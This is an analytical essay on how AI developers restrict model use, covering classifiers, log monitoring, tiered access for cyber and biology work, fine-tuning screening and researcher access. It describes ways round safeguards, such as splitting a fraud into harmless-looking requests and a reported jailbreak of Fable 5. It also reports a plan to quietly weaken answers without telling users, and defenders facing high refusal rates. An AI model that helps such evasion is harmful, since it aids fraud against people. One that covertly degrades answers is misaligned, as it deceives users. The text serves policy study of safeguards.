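Secrecy may not protect the methods for long. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, and anyone who can use a capable enough model might find the same flaws without seeing their work. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are therefore also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.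 The safeguards on the commercial models are part of structured access because they control how people use those models.

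## Restricting what a model may be used for

Premise 3 is that a hosted service can separate good uses from bad ones. Developers attempt this with several layers of use control, because every layer lets some misuse through. Suppose a fraudster wants a hosted model to write messages that appear to come from a pension provider and trick retired people into handing over their bank details.

### From written rules to stored logs

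The developer's usage policy, the written rules that customers accept when they sign up, would forbid the scheme. Honest customers can learn the limits from the policy, and it gives the developer grounds to close an account for a breach, but the developer needs some other way to detect the breach.

Developers also train models to refuse some requests. A model will probably decline if a fraudster asks for a letter to cheat pensioners, but it has little reason to refuse a letter inviting members to confirm their details, because real pension providers send such letters. The model can judge only from the conversation, most of which the fraudster writes. The fraudster can also split the work, using one conversation for the letter, another for a polite telephone script and a third for a spreadsheet to track replies, all of which an honest office manager might request.

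A developer can retrain the classifiers that check inputs and outputs without changing the main model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. But a classifier detects only the kinds of content its developer trained it to detect. Fable 5's blocking classifiers target offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology, distillation and some work on building leading language models. A pension letter fits none of these categories, and even a fraud classifier would not flag it, because the requests look like three ordinary office tasks.

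When a classifier flags a request, the developer can send it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. This does less harm when the classifier is wrong, because an honest user still gets an answer. A malicious user gets no more help than the weaker model can give.

Rate limits cap how much one customer can send in a given time, whatever the content. They were a key part of the 2018 proposal for central access licensing. They would slow a fraudster who wanted 50,000 personalised letters, but not one who needed fifty. An insurer writing to all its policyholders might hit the same limit, and a fraudster with ten accounts would have ten times the allowance.

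Only a review of stored logs can connect the letter, the script and the spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over several accounts as well as several sessions. This review usually happens after the model has answered, so it can limit further harm, but the fraudster will already have the letter. It also covers only one developer's customers, so if the fraudster gets the letter from one company's model and the script from another's, neither company's logs will contain both.

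Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. That finding assumes that a cooperative company runs the model and that its users have low to medium capability. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, but has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes dangerous cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), from ambiguous ones, such as finding those flaws, which both defenders and attackers do. At launch, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers blocked both kinds.

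The classifiers also blocked some requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A student who asks why a program crashes when someone enters a very long password might fall into that band. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, the classifiers miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock only something in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

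In June, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that Anthropic placed in this minor category. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

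Users can sometimes bypass safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant. It aims to make bypasses take enough time and effort that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged in the launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

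When a classifier flags a request in Claude's apps, a less capable Opus model answers it in the same conversation. At launch this was always Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves, or the request stops.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The share was far higher for some users, because the classifiers initially blocked almost all biology queries. Demanding professional work may also trigger the classifiers more often than everyday chat does. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards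 diverted roughly 15% of the tasks.

Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

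Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. The figure therefore overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The remaining safeguards still lower the model's performance on programming tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1.

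Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, keeps strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 85% and 60% reductions apply to particular kinds of interruption, so they do not show what share of all sessions the safeguards now affect.

One set of safeguards was initially invisible to users. For some requests about building leading AI models, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user or switching models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Users who got a poor answer could not have known whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it, so they would have had no reason to report a false positive. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and made these safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives (Fortune, 2026).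 One drawback of visible safeguards is that malicious users can also see which requests the classifiers caught.

Fable 5's record partly supports premise 3. Anthropic could separate questions about a blood test from questions about virology because their subjects differ. Within virology, the same question can come from a vaccine developer or an attacker, and the classifier sends both to the weaker model. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can recognise a request to do such work but often can't identify the reason for it.

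### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. For example, if 1,000 of 100 million sessions are harmful, a classifier that detects 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 990 harmful sessions and about 1 million harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
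| Harmless | 999,990 | 98,999,010 | 99,999,000 |
| All sessions | 1,000,980 | 98,999,020 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier catches 990 harmful sessions but raises about a million flags in total, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 people working full time for a year. If every session came from a different customer, closing each flagged account would cut off about a thousand honest customers for every dishonest one.

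A second check helps a great deal in theory. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 980 of the 11,000 sessions still flagged would be harmful, or roughly one in eleven. Real checks would probably do worse, because different classifiers are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

These numbers help explain why a developer might reroute a request after one flag but look for more evidence before banning anyone. Rerouting can still cost honest users money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has replied. It says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives are least common in these categories.

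The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the harm. Ten missed sessions would matter little if each produced one phishing email, but a single missed session could be disastrous if it helped someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said it blocked almost all biology at first because of the possibility of catastrophe.

The calculation also assumes that each session is either harmful or harmless. In the pension fraud, no single session needs to look harmful, so a classifier could score perfectly on individual sessions and still miss the scheme.

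### What monitoring has caught

Developers' misuse reports show that a campaign can run for months before anyone stops it. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a Chinese group that had used Claude during a nine-month campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The report also described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the extortion, built a classifier to detect similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

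In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. They divided the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

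OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Such reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what fraction it catches, because they leave out the cases the developer missed.

By September 2026 Anthropic had seen attempts ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving AI agents that carried out destructive actions on their own. In some cases the attackers stole a business customer's credentials. Vetting the customer would not have prevented this, because the account belonged to a legitimate company. Anthropic says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

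### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Stored logs can hold a hospital's patient notes or a law firm's advice to a client. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A government can demand a conversation from a developer only if the developer still has it, and the consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that retained logs bring safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility".

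Anthropic first responded by limiting who could read the logs it required for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof record shows each time they do. With many false alarms, though, much of what reviewers open may be innocent. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, still found it difficult to use models that required data retention.

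OpenAI makes similar exceptions to privacy in ChatGPT. It is developing features to keep conversations private even from its own employees, but says automated systems will still look for serious misuse. These systems may pass the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing for businesses in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's existing checks for customers with zero data retention assess each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This protects the customer's text, but the signal may also give OpenAI less evidence for deciding whether a flag is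 a false alarm.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find people to handle the alerts.

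Warning a customer about misuse should work well when the customer is a bank and a thief is using an employee's password, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It would work badly if the people running the customer's company were responsible for the misuse, since they would receive the warning. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still check their requests, but might not detect misuse in a task that looked harmless by itself.

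While the new system is phased in, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement in response to misuse, but without the logs it is less likely to notice a scheme like the pension fraud.

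## Deciding who may use which capabilities

A company's security team and a criminal might both ask a model to check whether a known attack works on the company's server. Only the team has the owner's permission, but the two requests could be identical, so developers look at who is asking as well as what they ask for. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model, the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access.

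OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this idea to build access tiers, which are levels of access that each have their own entry conditions and permitted capabilities. In 2022 OpenAI stopped reviewing every application that customers built on GPT-3. The new tiers bring back advance checks, but only for people who want the most sensitive capabilities.

### What a developer can check

AI developers have borrowed know-your-customer checks from banks, which have to find out who their customers are before opening accounts. OpenAI verifies the identity of individual applicants and requires them to be at least 18. A verified name reveals little about someone's intentions, but it makes it harder for a banned user to return with a new account and gives investigators a person to look for.

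Organisations go through more steps. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, they fill in a form and confirm their business details through Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI then decides whether they are eligible and suitable. An applicant's employer is useful evidence because a bank or hospital has an obvious reason to defend its systems and can supervise the people who use the model.

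Purpose and permission are much harder to verify. Applicants describe the defensive work they plan to do, and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI relies partly on legal attestations, in which applicants formally declare that they will follow the rules. It could ask for the contract behind each penetration test (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses), but a firm with dozens of clients would have to keep sending new contracts, and OpenAI would have to check that they were genuine.

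Account security is easier to check because the developer runs the login system. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is signing in. A user can be tricked into typing a password into a fake website, but the key will not work there. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not meet the requirement, because software can copy it to another device.

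### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI announced the programme in February 2026 in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a small number of organisations received more permissive models. By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

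- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access, which blocked fewer requests to find vulnerabilities, analyse malware or test patches.
- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration tests and simulated attacks, subject to stronger verification and account controls.

OpenAI illustrated the differences with two requests. The first was for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. Standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system was running an affected version. With trusted access, the same model wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable server to try it on. The second request was to run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it.

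OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered to the highest tier of users, mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5. The model was not meant to be much better at hacking.

OpenAI said its safeguards would still block approved members' attempts to steal login details, deploy malware, attack other people's systems or hide inside a network. Members also may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Since June, security companies have been able to do that through a separate partner programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

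In August OpenAI renamed the two upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. It tested the models on advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting round a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, so the tiny gain suggests that the model's own training caused most of the refusals. The test is weak evidence of Blue's value for everyday defence, because it consisted of the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red.

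By December 2026 the tiers covered a longer list of models.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Blue's models, plus GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and others |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
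| Typical work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis and incident response | Penetration testing and exploit development |

OpenAI has tightened the criteria as its models have improved. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red access as an exception. Blue members get no reduction in refusals on OpenAI's newest models. A likely reason is that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says it is working to extend the lighter safeguards on Astra to Blue members.

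The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. By default, approved organisations can reach the model through the API only from network addresses they have registered. Projects with zero data retention generally must use Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system for detecting misuse without keeping the customer's text.

OpenAI also uses what it knows about users to restrict their access. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which in effect puts them in a tier below standard access.

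### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Early participants included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* contrasts this invitation-only approach with OpenAI's, which admits many more people after verifying them.

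In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included power, healthcare and communications organisations, as well as companies and non-profits whose code many others use. Anthropic did not name the new members, so outsiders could not check how consistently it had applied its criteria. OpenAI said in April that it was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but these figures are not directly comparable because they describe a plan rather than the number admitted.

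A week after the June expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing's members Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost the same. After this split, Anthropic had to decide only who could use a few of the model's capabilities, rather than who could use the model at all. A novelist or an accountant could use the rest without being vetted.

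Toh and Jain instead propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. They would place a whole system in the highest tier called for by any one of its capability, autonomy, field of use or purpose. Only vetted organisations could use a frontier system, and only for vetted purposes. This would rely less on classifiers, but would also keep the novelist from using a model as capable as Fable 5.

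Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the safeguards around one model, whereas OpenAI also trains separate models for its highest tier. Special training can improve skills as well as reduce refusals, but the specialised model is not always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. A separate model can also fall behind the general models. The newest specialised model is GPT-6 Cyber, while Red members can already use the general GPT-6.2 models with fewer refusals.

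Anthropic has since added a way to apply, the Cyber Verification Program, which originally gave organisations lighter safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the programme would expand to Mythos. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* described it as available to vetted individuals as well as organisations. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

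Glasswing continues alongside the verification programme. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is expanding Glasswing with US government partners and focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's abilities in a form that requires less trust in the user. It put Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product that returns only certain results, such as a vulnerability or a patch for it. The product refuses requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. People who need riskier capabilities must apply to the verification programme. The scanner's descriptions of flaws are still dual-use.

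### Access for biologists

Anthropic's biology programme follows the same pattern. In June it planned to admit a small number of researchers from life science organisations and lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for them, while leaving the cybersecurity safeguards in place. Approval in one field does not extend to the other, since a virologist, for example, has no special need for help with hacking. Researchers now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

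Anthropic's tests show why both access and restriction matter. In one dual-use task, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes to a virus used to deliver gene therapies would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Anthropic also says that its own protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5, so wrongly refusing a medical laboratory could set back its work considerably.

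Identity may be weaker evidence in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show that the owner of a network has agreed to the test, but a virus family has no comparable owner to give permission. A university's biosafety committee can confirm that it approved an experiment, but not what a researcher will do with a design afterward.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a researcher with no employer looks for flaws in widely used software and reports them to its makers. The researcher can apply for OpenAI's Blue with a paid account, an identity check and a security key. OpenAI also considers whether applicants can strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which may favour researchers with a public record over equally honest beginners. Even if approved, the researcher can't apply for Red, which allows the more advanced exploit work that can prove a flaw is serious. Anthropic, by contrast,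 used to accept only organisations but now accepts individuals too, so the same researcher could be eligible for Anthropic's strongest cyber capabilities but not OpenAI's.

A small hospital outside the United States faces different obstacles. It may be in a country where OpenAI does not offer Daybreak, in which case OpenAI can't approve it however good its reasons. To join Glasswing, it has to meet strict security requirements, which are hardest to meet for the organisations that most need help with security. It may also have no staff who could use the model well.

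OpenAI has tried to reach such organisations in other ways. A security company in the partner programme can use the model on the hospital's behalf. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* lists non-profits and organisations with limited security resources among the intended recipients. But OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying does not guarantee funding or model access. A small hospital also runs mostly other companies' software, so it might gain more if those companies had access and fixed their products.

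The third case is an approved employee who turns malicious, perhaps after a rival offers money for a way into a client's network. The employee has already passed every check, and the employer is real. An administrator can reduce the number of people who could do this by limiting access to particular staff and projects. Monitoring may reveal an unusual target, but that may not indicate misuse, because penetration testers routinely attack unfamiliar systems.

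Refusals offer less protection in the highest tier, because that tier is meant to reduce them. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with a request for a tool that gets past a computer's password protection and reads a browser's saved data. This is close to the theft of login details, which OpenAI forbids, and whether it is theft depends on whose computer it is. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should help prevent the model from acting on the wrong system by mistake, but a malicious employee could give it a false scope.

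Identity checks are most useful here after harm has happened, because they connect the activity to a named person and a contract. They may also deter some employees from trying to cause harm.

If someone steals an approved account instead, the checks lead investigators to an innocent person, so OpenAI puts a lot of effort into login security. Individual members can't sign in with a password or an emailed code, and anyone who uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours. Support staff can't bypass the system, so members who lose all their keys may lose the account permanently. Organisations need single sign-on wherever they use Red, which lets an employer manage its staff's logins centrally.

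These measures protect logins better than they protect API keys, which software must store to send requests automatically. A thief who copies an API key can use it without the employee's security key. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of registered network addresses should block a thief working from elsewhere, but not one who has already broken into the organisation's network. People without authorisation have already used Mythos Preview.

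### Wrong admissions and wrong refusals

A stricter check keeps out more malicious applicants and also more honest ones. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is malicious, *H* the harm that a malicious applicant would do with the extra access, and *B* the good that an honest one would do. On average, admitting the applicant does more good than harm when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

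If a malicious user would do 999 times as much harm as a legitimate user would do good, the developer should admit an applicant only if the chance of malice is below one in a thousand. More capable models can increase the potential harm, which is a reason to demand more evidence before granting access to them, but they can also increase the benefit because defenders can do more with them too. Identity checks help the developer estimate the chance of malice, while monitoring and the remaining safeguards reduce the harm a malicious user can do. Nobody knows the true values, and applicants without an employer may be refused because the developer is unsure how likely they are to be malicious, rather than because the likelihood is high.

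Most of the public evidence concerns people who were wrongly excluded. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Even approved defenders faced them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced work, and security researchers complained about persistent refusals.

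Slow approval can also exclude people. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during a security incident. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it can do so only for organisations approved before an attack, because one that applies during an emergency has to wait for OpenAI's review.

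Monitoring reduces the harm from a wrongly admitted user, but it can also deter defenders of the most important systems from joining. The Next Web points out that teams working on sensitive or classified systems may not accept OpenAI's monitoring, and that anyone who stole OpenAI's logs could learn about unpatched flaws at many of the programme's members.

Wrongly admitting a malicious user to an access program leaves less public evidence than wrongly refusing a defender, because a refused defender has good reason to complain, while someone misusing access would want to avoid attention. The small number of known wrongful admissions therefore does not show that the checks work.

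OpenAI has acknowledged a technical problem in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply. They had to meet the current criteria, and OpenAI did not promise to readmit them even if they had done nothing wrong. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

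## Letting users adapt and study a model they do not hold

Shevlane hoped that hosting could at least partly recover two advantages of open release. Customers could have a model adapted to their needs, subject to the developer's approval, and outside researchers could examine its inner workings. Premise 4 assumes that the developer can protect the service from copying and bypass. That is harder when the service does more than answer questions, because changing the model may weaken its safeguards and internal details may help someone rebuild it.

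### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters in its own format can collect examples, each pairing a patient's notes with the letter a doctor wrote from them, and upload them to the provider in one file. Engineers call training on such examples supervised fine-tuning because each one includes the right answer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones.

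The provider then screens the file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and other older OpenAI models, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If any example is too severe, the job fails, the customer is not charged, and a message lists the categories involved. The hospital's file could fail this check without any harmful intent, since letters from a psychiatric ward may describe self-harm.

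OpenAI's refusals can be harder to interpret. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer quotes a message rejecting a file for unsafe training data, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. A vague refusal gives an attacker little useful information, but it also leaves an honest customer guessing which lines to remove.

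If the file passes, the provider trains the model on it and tests the result. OpenAI checks the tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, sensitive data and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and does not let customers change the pass mark. Testing after training can also catch cases where harmless data have weakened the model's refusals.

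Finally, the provider hosts the tuned model. On Microsoft's service for models from its catalogue, the hospital cannot download its version, but nobody else may use it and the hospital can delete it at any time. The provider can still refuse individual requests or close the account, as it can with an ordinary model.

These later powers matter because research has shown that data screening can miss harmful training, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) notes. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) argued that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer in risk to open models than to other closed ones. That is fair for a host that relies on the refusals trained into its model, but less so for one that also runs separate classifiers on every request and answer, because a customer's training does not alter those classifiers.

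### Fine-tuning rules in 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026. On 2 July OpenAI excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice, so the closure is not evidence that fine-tuning proved too dangerous to offer. The platform was already falling behind, since the only models listed for supervised fine-tuning are three versions of GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

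Anthropic's models are no easier to adapt. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Claude model for fine-tuning, Claude 3 Haiku, in one region. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Haiku became a legacy model there in March 2026, which ruled out new fine-tuning jobs, and AWS removed it from the region in September.

Google still offers fine-tuning on a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers can supply examples, as the hospital did, or use reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains that the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule, the model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The hospital might give points for each medicine in the notes that the letter mentions correctly. To vet such a job, a provider must examine the scoring rule as well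 as the data. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an optional test of quality, such as fluency, but sets out no safety thresholds like OpenAI's. Google may apply some without describing them there.

It is therefore technically practical for a developer to let users make approved changes to its model. But a hospital that wanted to adapt one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest models in late 2026 would probably have to do so by writing better instructions, or download an open-weight model instead.

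### From plain queries to the weights

Universities depend on access to other people's models because they train few large ones themselves. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that academic laboratories produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. When a company publishes a model, academics use it heavily. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 it featured in 65 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended structured access programmes so that academics could also scrutinise models that companies do not publish.

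Users usually access a model by sending requests and reading the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Bucknall and Trager (2023) and Casper and colleagues (2024) for the view that the APIs of the time were too shallow and inflexible for much research and evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper co-wrote with Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller account of the access options. It cites Casper and colleagues (2024) for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, and testers may never hit that trigger because they can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests.

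They can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095), but a million users asking once each would get it about a hundred times. If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each successive word, the tester can write out the dangerous answer and calculate its probability directly. This works only for answers the tester thinks of in advance.

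Other kinds of access reveal more about the model. With access to its activations, the numbers its processing units produce as it handles a request, researchers can sometimes read what the model represents internally. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) also called for access to older versions, documentation and the base model, which is the model before its developer trains it to behave as an assistant. The table lists the main kinds of access and what each exposes.

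| Access | What it can reveal | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain queries | Obvious dangerous abilities and jailbreaks | Little beyond the risks of ordinary use |
| Queries without refusals or filters, with the model's written reasoning | Whether a poor answer reflects a refusal or a lack of ability | Harmful use of an unrestricted model |
| Output probabilities | Answers that the model gives only rarely | Clues to the model's size and design |
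| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts fail to bring out | Leaks of data and methods that defeat the safeguards |
| Internal activations | Abilities and internal states that the answers do not show | More material for reconstructing parts of the model |
| Older versions | How an ability developed, and whether earlier results hold up | The cost of keeping old models running |
| Documentation | What the model probably learned and how the developer tested it | Leaks of trade secrets and known weaknesses |

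Researchers can study a model without the developer handing over the weights. Shevlane suggested that they could send the developer an automated analysis tool, which the developer would run before returning the results. Bucknall and Trager, like Casper and colleagues, proposed APIs that let researchers use deeper methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Many researchers would still prefer a copy, because work on a model's inner mechanisms often requires the weights, as Solaiman and colleagues note. A copy also lets a researcher follow up a surprising result without waiting for the developer to approve another tool.

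### What outsiders received in 2025 and 2026

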